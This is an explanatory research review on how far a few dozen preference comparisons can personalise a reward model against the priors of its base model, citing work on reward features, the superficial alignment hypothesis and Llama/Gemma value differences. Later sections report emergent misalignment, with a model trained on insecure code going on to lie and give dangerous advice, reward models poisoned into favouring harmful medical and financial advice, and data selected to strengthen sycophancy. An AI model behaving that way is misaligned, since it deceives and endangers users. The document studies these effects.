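Suppose the two hypotheses predict opposite answers to every question, and the person's answers match their real preference 70% of the time. An answer that fits *r*₁ has probability 0.7 under *r*₁ and 0.3 under *r*₂, so it multiplies the odds of *r*₁ over *r*₂ by 7/3, while an answer that fits *r*₂ divides them by 7/3. Ten answers that all fit *r*₁ multiply the odds by (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800.

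At 70% reliability, however, ten answers all match the person's real preference only 3% of the time. A more typical result is seven answers one way and three the other. The three cancel three of the seven, leaving a lead of four and a factor of (7/3)⁴, or about 30.

| Prior odds against the person's real preference | After a seven-to-three split | After ten unanimous answers |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 30 to 1 in favour | 4,800 to 1 in favour |
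| 10 to 1 | 3 to 1 in favour | 480 to 1 in favour |
| 1,000 to 1 | 34 to 1 against | 5 to 1 in favour |
| 100,000 to 1 | 3,400 to 1 against | 21 to 1 against |

If a person's answers are 70% reliable, overturning a prior of 1,000 to 1 takes nine more answers against it than for it, which requires 22 or 23 questions on average. If they are 90% reliable, ten answers typically split nine to one, which multiplies the odds by 9⁸, or about 43 million, far more than the 1,000 needed.

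A strong prior can be accurate overall and still lead a system to misjudge people with unusual tastes. Suppose about one person in 1,000 has a particular unusual taste. Among a million people, about 270 of those with the unusual taste would favour it in seven of ten comparisons, but so would about 9,000 people with the ordinary taste, because they answer some comparisons by mistake. A system that assumes the ordinary taste when it sees these answers will be right about the 9,000 and wrong about the 270.

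If both hypotheses predict the same answers, each answer multiplies the odds between them by one, so the five emails did not change the prior odds of brevity versus bluntness.

### Where the prior enters

In most systems, the prior odds are implicit in the base model, the reward model's features and the responses the person gets to compare.

The base model's own tendencies affect what the tuned model writes. Under the formula for fine-tuning with a penalty, the odds between two drafts are

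$$\frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi^*(B \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(A \mid x)}{\pi_0(B \mid x)} \times e^{(r(x,A)-r(x,B))/\beta}$$

If the base model is 1,000 times as likely to write the polite draft as the blunt one, the blunt draft's reward must be 6.9*β* higher for the two to become equally likely.

Pretraining may also determine which traits go together. The forum post *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* discusses a theory that language models learn to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects one as the default. If that is right, choosing the blunt email in five comparisons could shift a model toward a brusque character, who would also write a blunt letter of condolence. The post notes that the theory leaves open how much of a model's behaviour its character explains.

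A reward model can respond only to differences that its features represent. Many reward models use a pretrained network to turn each response into a list of numbers, which are its features, and then compute the reward from that list. If two responses get the same numbers, they get the same reward, no matter which one the person chose. These reward models also partly inherit the pretrained network's leanings.

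A person can only choose among the available responses, which a pretrained model usually writes. Suppose 1 in 100 of the model's responses has the style the person wants. A pool of 20 independent responses will contain none in that style 82% of the time, in which case no questions about the pool can find one.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play video games using comparisons between short clips of the agents' play. Normally, the agent kept supplying new clips as it improved, but in one test all the clips came from the beginning of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. A program that knew the true score had made thousands of comparisons without error, but the early clips didn't cover the situations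 the agents met later, so the learned reward captured only part of the real one.

### A prior learned from other people

Low-rank reward models learn which features matter from other people's comparisons. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) represents rewards as a table with a row for each person and a column for each possible response, and assumes that every row is a weighted sum of a few shared rows. There are too many possible responses to store a column for each, so a network calculates the shared rows' values for any response it receives.

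Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use nearly the same model. The reward of person *h* is

$$r_h(x,y) = w_{h,1}\,\phi_1(x,y) + \dots + w_{h,d}\,\phi_d(x,y)$$

where the features *φ* are the same for everyone and the weights *w* belong to one person. The method has three steps:

1. Developers collect comparisons from many people and record which choices came from the same person.
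2. They train the features and all these people's weights together, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model.
3. For a new person, they freeze the features and fit only the weights.

The third step is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. The fitting problem is convex, so a standard method can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. In Barreto and colleagues' experiments, the shared part was a language model with about 2 billion parameters, and one version had only 32 weights for each person.

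A new person needs to give only a few answers because the features have already narrowed the problem. Suppose someone picks the blunter of two drafts 70% of the time when the drafts differ by one unit of bluntness, which corresponds to a weight of 0.85. If bluntness is the only feature, twenty answers give an estimate of this weight with a standard error of about 0.5. If there are ten features and each question tests one of them, each weight gets only two answers, and the standard error rises to roughly 1.5, nearly twice the weight.

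Barreto and colleagues tested their method on simulated people who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. There were 2¹³ = 8,192 possible people, so a system given the 13 properties would need 13 bits to identify any one of them. Their method, however, had to learn its features from other simulated people's choices.

How well such a prior fits a newcomer depends on how many other people it came from. Suppose *m* people each make *n* comparisons. Barreto and colleagues derive a limit on the gap between a model's error on these comparisons and its error on people in general. For large *m*, the limit is approximately

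$$\sqrt{\frac{2g}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}$$

Here *g* depends only on how certain the guarantee has to be. *V*_within measures how much the model's error varies among one person's comparisons, and *V*_between measures how much its average error varies from person to person. More comparisons from the same people reduce only the first term, so some uncertainty remains however many comparisons each person makes. If the two variances are equal, 10,000 people with one comparison each give a limit about seven times smaller than 100 people with 100 each. But the limit only concerns how well a measured error carries over to new people. A system can't learn which tastes go together in one person from a single answer per person, so it needs several answers from at least some people to learn useful features.

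### Wishes outside the features

If the shared features don't include what a person cares about, the reward model will attribute their answers to something else or treat them as noise. Suppose exactly one draft in each pair includes a question about the recipient's family, and someone always picks that draft, but the reward model has no feature for it. If that draft is the longer one in 80% of the pairs, the person picks the longer draft 80% of the time, and the regression gives length a weight of log 4, or about 1.4. The assistant then starts writing longer emails, and more pairs of the same kind only reduce the uncertainty in that weight. If the longer draft included the family question in half the pairs, the regression would instead give length a weight of about zero, and the person would often appear to choose at random.

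Weights can be hard to learn even when the right features are present. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) expresses an agent's priorities as a weighted sum of several values. In its simulation of people choosing routes through a road network, correlations between the values made the weights harder to recover, just as brevity and bluntness were hard to separate in the five emails.

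The rules for the weights can also prevent the system from representing some people's preferences. Bose and colleagues require each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to one, so the system treats a newcomer as a mixture of the shared rewards. If every shared reward ranks draft A above draft B, so does every mixture. The system will then predict that a person who prefers B prefers A, however many questions they answer, because it has in effect given their taste a prior probability of zero. Barreto and colleagues allow negative weights, which let their system reverse an existing feature but not add a new one.

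Barreto and colleagues also show why the features have to be learned from data that separates one person's choices from another's. They took the features of a standard reward model, trained on everyone's choices pooled together, and fitted new weights to ten answers from each simulated newcomer. This predicted the newcomers' choices no better than the standard model did without any of their answers, whereas features learned with each person's choices kept separate predicted about 70% of them correctly. If half of all people like adverbs and half dislike them, the effects cancel in the pooled choices, so representing adverbs does little to improve a model's predictions.

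### Measuring what a pretrained model supplies

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a language model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023, after turning a pretrained model into a capable assistant with 1,000 examples. The hypothesis was hard to test because they didn't define "knowledge" or "abilities" precisely.

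Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace those words with something they can measure. They define a task as a set of possible inputs, a probability for each input and a rule for scoring outputs. In grade-school mathematics, for example, the inputs are word problems, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The complexity of a task *T* at performance *δ* is the length, in bits, of the shortest program with an average score of at least *δ*. If the program can also use a pretrained model, whose weights *θ* don't count toward its length, the complexity is

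$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The information a model contains about a task is the amount by which it shortens the program for that task. Under the hypothesis, many tasks would require a long program without the model but only a short one with it.

No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and measured them. Each one gives an upper limit on the complexity. They counted the Python script and any data stored with it, but not standard software libraries or the work that went into finding the program. They used three kinds of program:

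- Training programs contain example problems with solutions, and fine-tune the model on them before it answers anything.
- Adapter programs contain a small set of additional weights that the researchers had trained beforehand.
- Prompt programs contain a few examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, for the model to read before each problem.

The researchers measured how long the examples would be if the model compressed them, so text the model could have predicted adds very little length.

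The three pretrained models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, at first solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. The shortest programs were mostly prompts, and the script for those takes 3,704 bits. If this program was one of them, its examples took up only 654 bits. In translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised the score of Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard measure of similarity to human translations. The models needed programs of about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, to come close to their best results at following instructions such as "do not use commas".

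Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models at different stages of training. With random weights, Olmo3-7B solved at most 1.1% of the mathematics problems with any program they tried. After pretraining it could reach 67.6%, but this took a program of about 5 million bits. For SmolLM3, the smallest model, the best result after pretraining was 58.4%, which took about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. Post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, raised SmolLM3's best result to 82.8%. Post-trained models also reached high scores with much shorter programs, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved their results.

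Part of this drop may have occurred because the post-training data for both models included training examples for these mathematics and instruction tasks. Still, people who compare responses usually work with a post-trained assistant. Such an assistant needs little further information to do well at what its developers trained it for, but that may not include an individual's unusual wishes.

### Critics of the hypothesis

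Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, call the hypothesis an oversimplification at best. They fine-tuned several pretrained models on increasing numbers of examples and sorted the remaining mistakes by type. Style and formatting mistakes stopped falling after about 100 examples, but reasoning mistakes kept falling into the thousands, and accuracy rose as a power of the number of examples.

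In one test, they trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on Zhou and colleagues' 1,000 general examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The first copy solved 14.7% of new problems and the second 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared the two copies' answers, it chose the first copy's 84.4% of the time and the second's only 0.24%. The judge was a language model, so people might have chosen differently. Still, the result shows that a judge can favour a conversational style so strongly that its comparisons hide a large difference in skill.

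*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tests how much of a tuned model's behaviour a pretrained model can reproduce if only its output layer changes. Changing that layer was enough to make the model safe and reduce toxic language, but it still fell short of the tuned model in mathematics and in answering questions truthfully. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* also rejects the hypothesis that later training changes little beyond style. It favours the view that this training draws out abilities already in the model.

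Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the critics' findings fit their version of the hypothesis, because it specifies a level of performance. A short program may reach a good score even if the best possible score takes far more information. In mathematics, Olmo3-32B reached 72.2% with one program and 78.4% with another some 275 times as long, at about 1.2 million bits. Their longest programs did little better than that. They also found that changing only the output layer took longer programs and gave lower scores than other methods. A failure of that method therefore doesn't show that a task needs a lot of new information.

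This reply reconciles the measurements but makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no threshold for program length or score because they see no principled place to draw one. They also can't measure how long a program would have to be without a pretrained model, so they can't say how many bits the model saves.

### One bit on someone else's text

Fifty comparisons provide much less information than the short programs do. Most of these programs contain example texts, while a comparison only adds a label to texts that someone else wrote. Even a short compressed prompt contains 654 bits, which is 13 times what fifty error-free choices can carry and about 110 times what fifty choices at 70% reliability can.

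In the email example, suppose each of the ten drafts takes 200 bits to store after compression. A prompt with all ten drafts and the person's choices then contains 2,000 bits of text and 5 bits from the person. The model can infer the task, the subjects of the emails and the two styles being compared from the drafts alone. If the assistant writes a good sixth email, most of the information it used may have come from the drafts. A person who wrote one of the emails themselves would supply far more than one bit, because they would choose the wording.

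Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, studied a kind of training closer to comparisons. The model writes its own answers to mathematics problems and receives a reward only when an answer is right. The researchers argue that, because the model wrote the answers itself, all the useful information in this training is in the rewards, which carry at most one bit per answer.

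Morris and colleagues trained only 13 numbers, totaling 208 bits. Each number sets the strength of a fixed, randomly chosen adjustment to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training these numbers with rewards for correct answers raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%, while training them on worked solutions raised it only to 83%. The researchers explain that worked solutions include many details that don't matter, and 13 numbers are too few to store them.

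But finding those 208 bits took a lot of feedback. The model went through about 7,500 problems three times, writing four answers to each problem on each pass. That produced about 90,000 rewards, 1,800 times as many labels as a person gives in fifty comparisons. So even when a small change can produce the right behaviour, a few labels may not be enough to find it.

The size of the change also depended on the base model. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same accuracy, perhaps because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics and note that the result may not hold in other fields, such as creative writing.

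Both sets of experiments also measured skill, using scoring rules that are the same for everyone. Task complexity could in principle apply to personal wishes if the scoring rule were one person's judgement. A system that learned from fifty comparisons would then be a program with the same code, base model and pairs of responses for everybody, plus fifty bits specific to the person. It could behave in at most 2⁵⁰ different ways, and its best possible score would depend on whether any of them suited that person. Neither Vergara-Browne and colleagues nor Morris and colleagues tested this.

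### A backflip learned without pretraining

Comparisons can also teach a system that starts with no pretrained model. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, using 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

The network that controlled the robot and the three networks that estimated the reward all started with random weights. Each reward network had only two layers of 64 units. In each comparison, a person watched two clips of about 1.5 seconds and picked the one closer to a backflip. About a quarter of the comparisons came from the first stage, when the robot moved at random. The reward networks learned from the person's choices under the Bradley–Terry model, assuming a 10% chance that the person had answered at random. The robot then practised to earn more of the estimated reward, which produced new clips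 to compare. The system chose the pairs on which the three separately trained reward networks disagreed most.

OpenAI's 2017 announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences*, describes the comparisons as 900 bits of feedback and reports that the robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. The simulator therefore supplied most of the information about how to move, and the person's choices only had to show which movements counted as a backflip.

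The inputs to the reward networks made this easier. OpenAI also published a reward function for backflips that the researchers had written by hand in two hours. It multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that depends on height and two other quantities, all taken from the robot's state and actions. The reward networks received the same kind of measurements, so they didn't have to learn to recognize rotation or height from images. With these inputs, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward in the standard robot tasks. In the video games, where the networks received only screen images, Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 comparisons and still fell short of training on the true reward in several games. The games were also harder to learn, so the inputs may explain only part of the difference.

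The same method did much worse with fewer comparisons in a later test by another team. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) gave it 350 comparisons, and the robot managed one backflip in eight seconds.

Each new behaviour also needed its own comparisons. Christiano and colleagues used another 800 to teach a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an agent in a driving game to drive alongside the other cars.

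## Training runs that keep the comparisons and change the model

To find out how much a base model contributes, researchers can train two reward models on the same comparisons, with the same settings, but starting from different base models. If the two score new responses differently, the difference must come from the base models. The other-user control instead keeps the model and changes the person.

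Two base models usually differ in pretraining text, size and architecture. They often also differ in instruction tuning, in which developers train a pretrained model on example answers so that it responds as an assistant. So the design doesn't show which property of a base model caused a difference in results.

### Love and freedom in public reward models

Christian and colleagues started from an odd result in their earlier work, in which they used public reward models to score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The same developer had trained two of the models on the same comparisons, but the one built from Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built from Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

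Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The researchers had the reward model score every token on its list as a complete answer, then ranked the tokens by score. This identifies exactly the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers, which a sample might miss.

The researchers measured the difference using lists of words that psychologists had compiled for two broad kinds of value. Agency concerns individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion concerns relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". The researchers compared ten leading reward models from RewardBench, a public ranking, six built from Llama and four from Gemma. Each model scored the words as answers to 54 questions, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

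For questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. For questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed, which would not happen if the models simply gave certain words high scores whatever the question.

The two families differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. If the ranks followed a bell curve, a random result from the higher family would beat one from the lower family about 61% of the time. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 and 2.3. The Llama-based models also scored love and friendship highly, but they put words like "freedom" and "opportunity" near the top as well.

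A separate set of word lists covered five moral themes. When asked about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the group that ranked the words higher for the best thing also ranked them higher for the worst thing, so those differences may have little to do with values.

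The ten models also differ in size, training data and training method, so this survey can't isolate the effect of the base model.

### The same difference before reward training

Christian and colleagues next checked whether the base models already showed the difference. They looked at the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assign to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same questions. Llama ranked agency nouns higher and Gemma ranked communion nouns higher, and this again reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. Both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned versions showed this pattern, so instruction tuning did not create it.

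They also compared the models without any word list. The formula for the ideal tuned model can be rearranged to give the reward that would turn one model into another. For a question *x* and an answer *y*, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama is

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{Llama}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Gemma}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where *c(x)* is the same for every answer. The trouble is that this can be enormous for answers neither model would ever give. If Gemma gives a meaningless token a probability of 10⁻¹² and Llama gives it 10⁻⁶, the logarithm is 13.8. The researchers therefore multiplied the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, which reduces this score to 0.000007. A word with a probability of 0.1 in Gemma and 0.4 in Llama scores 0.35.

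One test of the weighted score used a copy of Gemma trained to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". The score ranked all ten at the top when the questions had the same format as in training. Of the more than 85,000 tokens scored in the comparison of Gemma with Llama, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma model (2 to 27 billion), and the gap generally grew with model size.

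### Controlled training runs

For the controlled runs, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They used the Skywork dataset, which had about 77,000 comparisons, and subsets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback. They trained each model on its comparisons twice, in batches of 16, and saved a copy every 1,000 steps.

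On the Skywork data, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the first saved copy, after 16,000 comparisons. It narrowed over the next few copies as the models moved toward each other, then levelled off without closing. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model's scores rose for "families" and "marriages" and fell for "accuracy" and "decision".

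The number of comparisons affected the final gap, but their source made little difference. The Llama-based and Gemma-based models took roughly 100,000 comparisons to converge. This fits the odds calculation, since the two models started with different priors.

A third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, doesn't fit this account as well. The reward model built from it ranked communion words even higher than the Gemma-based one did. This leaning did not weaken during training on the Skywork data and may have grown. The gap between the Qwen-based model and the other two remained after 106,000 comparisons. If the comparisons simply pulled every reward model toward the same scores, the gap should have narrowed. Perhaps the base model also affects what a reward model learns from each comparison, because different networks represent the same two texts with different features.

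The gap was also large in a pair of public reward models, one built from Llama and one from Gemma, that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may preserve its leanings too.

### Honesty and kindness during training

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment on language models instead of reward models. Murthy and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each of two preference datasets with each of two methods, making eight combinations. One method used the direct training rule of Rafailov and colleagues, and the other used a separate reward model.

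The test was about tact. In a typical question, someone has baked a cake, and an expert who thinks it deserves a certain number of stars has to say how it tasted. The model picks one of eight remarks, such as "not amazing". Murthy and colleagues then fitted a formula from psychology that explains such choices as a weighted sum of three aims:

$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}$$

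The three terms stand for giving accurate information, making the listener feel good, and appearing to have a particular balance of honesty and kindness. The weights, *ω*, set how much each aim counts.

With both datasets and both methods, Qwen had a higher weight on information than Llama and a lower weight on appearances. Training on a dataset that rewards truthfulness and following instructions raised the weight on information in both models, and training on one that emphasises harmlessness raised the weight on the listener's feelings. But the largest changes came in the first quarter of training, and the models did not converge afterwards. Murthy and colleagues conclude that the base model may matter more than the dataset or the method.

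The one exception was the balance of honesty and kindness that a speaker wants to project, which the formula also estimates. In the runs with a separate reward model, this balance settled at about the same value in all four combinations, perhaps because those runs all used the same reward model.

### Comparisons that say little about values

The gaps that remain after so much training could mean either that a base model's leanings are hard to change or that the comparisons contained little information about those leanings. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) give evidence for the second explanation in *Value Drifts*. They asked models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

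Training on example answers changed these stances quickly. One Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Later training on a standard preference dataset usually changed the stances much less. With the direct training rule, no stance on the three reported topics moved by more than 13 points, though another method moved support for action on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected responses in such datasets usually express nearly the same values. When they built pairs that expressed different values, training on them could change the model's stances.

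We therefore can't infer from the figure of 100,000 comparisons how many a person would need to overturn a base model's leaning. Most of the comparisons in those runs may have concerned accuracy or clarity rather than love or freedom. A few dozen pairs that set love directly against freedom might shift the leaning more than thousands of ordinary ones.

### How narrow training spreads

Comparisons about one subject can also change a model's behaviour on others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code when users asked for programming help. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The training examples contained only code, so the connection to other bad behaviour must have come from what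 the model had already learned.

Examples in a prompt can change a model's behavior without any training. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which a model misbehaved on unrelated questions after its prompt listed questions with harmful answers. Systems that put a person's past choices in the prompt work similarly, although their examples are usually harmless.

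Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tested the effect with comparisons. They made 1,000 pairs of answers to medical questions and another 1,000 to financial ones. In each pair, one answer gave sound advice and the other gave plausible but harmful advice, and they labelled the harmful one as the winner. They trained four models on each set: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, and a public reward model built from each. The table shows how often each model favoured the harmful answer in 799 new pairs covering eight subjects. A language model counted as favouring the answer to which it gave the higher average probability per token.

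| Model | Before | After financial pairs | After medical pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama language model | 24.8% | 71.2% | 66.8% |
| Qwen language model | 22.5% | 30.9% | 30.0% |
| Llama reward model | 0% | 95.5% | 87.6% |
| Qwen reward model | 0% | 95.7% | 91.5% |

The language models learned from the same pairs by the same direct training rule, but Llama's preference for harmful answers rose by more than 40 points and Qwen's by only about 8, so how far the training generalized depended heavily on the model. The two reward models ended up almost alike. They had previously learned from 26 million comparisons, and 1,000 targeted ones reversed their preferences on this kind of advice. The language models that learned from comparisons still gave no misaligned answers when they wrote their own responses to open-ended questions.

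In a control run, Puri and Prakash trained the Llama reward model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was labelled as better. Afterwards, the model scored the harmful answer higher in 9.5% of the test pairs, up from none. They suggest that the politer answers were also vaguer and more reassuring, and that the harmful answers were reassuring too. As with the five emails, the choices fitted more than one explanation, and the model learned something unintended.

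After only ten training steps, or about 160 pairs, all the reward models still favoured sound advice overall. After training on medical pairs, the Llama reward model favoured the harmful answer in 8.1% of test pairs and the Qwen one in 0.9%. The same comparisons had therefore already affected the two models differently, although each figure comes from a single run.

### Changing only the earlier training

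Llama and Qwen differ in too many ways for these results to show what caused the difference. Other experiments change one part of a model's earlier training and then train every version on the same later examples. Those examples are demonstrations, which show the model what to do, rather than comparisons.

Some of the variation between models is luck. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports on 278 small models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their pretraining data. They did about equally well in pretraining and then had the same fine-tuning on an artificial task, but their accuracy on new cases varied sevenfold. Three models reached at least 40%, while 216 showed no clear sign of generalising. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap between Llama and Gemma, because that gap appears across many versions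 and sizes, but a comparison of just one model with another can't rule luck out.

The content of pretraining matters too, at least for some tasks. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used an artificial world in which each task has a normal and a "misaligned" version. The researchers varied how much of the misaligned version the pretraining data contained, then trained each model briefly on that version in one domain. For a hard task, the spread to other domains, relative to the change in the trained domain, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as that amount increased. For an easy task, this ratio hardly changed.

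*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the problem of the five emails. The researchers trained copies of one model on 190 million tokens of documents about a fictional shipping business, in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. One copy read about dispatchers who follow a fair-allocation charter, and the other about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both copies then learned from the same 8,192 examples of assignments. In each example, the charter and profit favoured the same crew.

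When the two aims conflicted in new cases, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. The examples were consistent with both aims, so the earlier documents determined which one each copy followed. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that clearly favoured the opposite aim. These few examples outweighed a very large number of documents, and the first copy now followed the charter 13% of the time while the second chose profit 46% of the time.

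The documents also had less effect under a different kind of training. Baines and colleagues rewarded another model for correct assignments instead of showing it the answers. With demonstrations, reading about the charter raised the rate of following it by 34 points compared with a control, but with rewards and no written reasoning, the increase was only 8 points. In a separate test on six other models, earlier documents significantly strengthened the effect of later examples in about half of the cases, and those cases differed by model. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after a model had been trained to reason.

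### Data that affects every model

Some training data has similar effects on different models. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes a search for narrow datasets that cause unexpected behaviour in one small Qwen model. The researchers then trained five other Qwen and Llama models on each dataset. In 72% of cases, the behaviour became significantly more common in all five. The rate ranged from 55% to 85% depending on the behaviour. This test only measures whether a side effect appears, so its strength could still vary widely between models.

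Comparisons can have such effects too. In an experiment from *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers selected 25,000 comparisons from a public set of 740,000. They looked for pairs where instructing a model to show a certain trait, such as flattering the user, increased its preference for the winning response. Training on these pairs strengthened the trait in all five models tested, four of which were unrelated to the model used to select them. With this many comparisons selected for one purpose, the data largely determined the direction of the change.

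Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, estimate how much a model's state before narrow training explains its behavior afterward. They trained models on narrow sets of bad examples and scored the models' answers to hundreds of other questions for harmlessness. These scores correlated with the original pretrained model's scores on the same questions at about 0.3 on average. The model's internal activity before the narrow training predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in the later scores. They point out that the earlier state doesn't determine everything, because the pattern of harm varied with the narrow dataset.

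### What this implies for fifty comparisons

The smallest of Christian and colleagues' training runs used 13,000 comparisons, 260 times the fifty that one person would give. At their batch size, fifty comparisons would be enough for only about three training steps, far too few to train a new reward model. A personal system would instead start with a trained model and either fit a per-user term or read the person's choices in a prompt, so it would keep most of the model's leanings. If 13,000 general comparisons don't remove the difference between Llama and Gemma, fifty of the same kind almost certainly won't.

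The results with conflicting examples suggest that fifty comparisons chosen to test a particular leaning might do much better. But those results came from 164 demonstrations and 1,000 comparisons, all without errors, and demonstrations carry far more information than comparisons.

Caution is also warranted because the controlled runs used models with only 2 or 3 billion parameters and measured one-word answers, although the researchers' earlier work found similar patterns in answers of several words. The comparisons also came from large pooled datasets, in which opposite preferences can cancel out.

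To test this directly, researchers would build the same kind of personalized system from several base models, using, say, zero, five, twenty and fifty of each person's comparisons, and repeat each fit with different random seeds. They would then test the systems on cases unlike the ones the person had judged. If someone had compared work emails, for example, each system might predict the probability that they would prefer a blunt letter of condolence.

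| | After Ana's 50 comparisons | After Ben's 50 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Base model 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Base model 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

In this example, changing the person moves the prediction by 20 points and changing the base model moves it by 30. If base model 2 had predicted 0.40 for both people, it would not have extended their email choices to letters, while base model 1 would have. Ana and Ben could then choose between real letters to show which base model had extended their choices correctly. If a person's comparisons determine the system's behaviour, different base models' predictions should move closer together as the number of comparisons rises from zero to fifty.

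## Tests with simulated users and altered profiles

Nobody has a full record of what a real person wants, so researchers can only test a system's predictions against more of that person's choices. If a program answers the comparisons instead, researchers set its preferences in advance and can measure how much of them the system recovers. Simulated users are also cheap, and researchers can repeat a test with a single detail changed. Pădurean, Shenfeld, Eldagla and their colleagues all used simulated users as well as real people's choices.

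Some simulated users are formulas, such as a weighted sum of features. Others are language models that read a person's profile and answer as that person. In *PRISM-X* (2026), for example, GPT-4o played each participant in a human study, using their demographics, their description of their values and the instructions they had written for an assistant.

### When the user and the learner share a prior

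When one language model plays the user and another learns from its choices, both may have picked up the same stereotypes in pretraining. Suppose 30% of people who choose blunt work emails would also want a blunt letter of condolence, but a language model playing such a person picks the blunt letter 90% of the time. A learner with the same association would predict a blunt letter for everyone who chose blunt emails. It would be right 90% of the time in the simulation but only 30% with real people.

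The other-user control would not reveal this mistake. Given the comparisons of someone who chose polite emails, the learner would predict a polite letter and usually be wrong about the first user, so the first user's own comparisons would seem to add a great deal. Those comparisons did determine which stereotype the learner applied, but the link between emails and letters came from pretraining.

There is evidence that language models play people as types. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested four models that answered survey questions as individuals with given demographics. Their answers were no more accurate than predictions from the demographics alone, and on questions about values they were substantially less accurate. *PrivacySIM* (2026) found that models with no description of a user's attitudes to privacy defaulted to an average user, which made them inaccurate about people who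 were more protective of their data. With such a description, they were least accurate about people with a lot of experience of AI. The paper suggests that the models took this experience as a sign of willingness to share data with AI, when these people may be more cautious.

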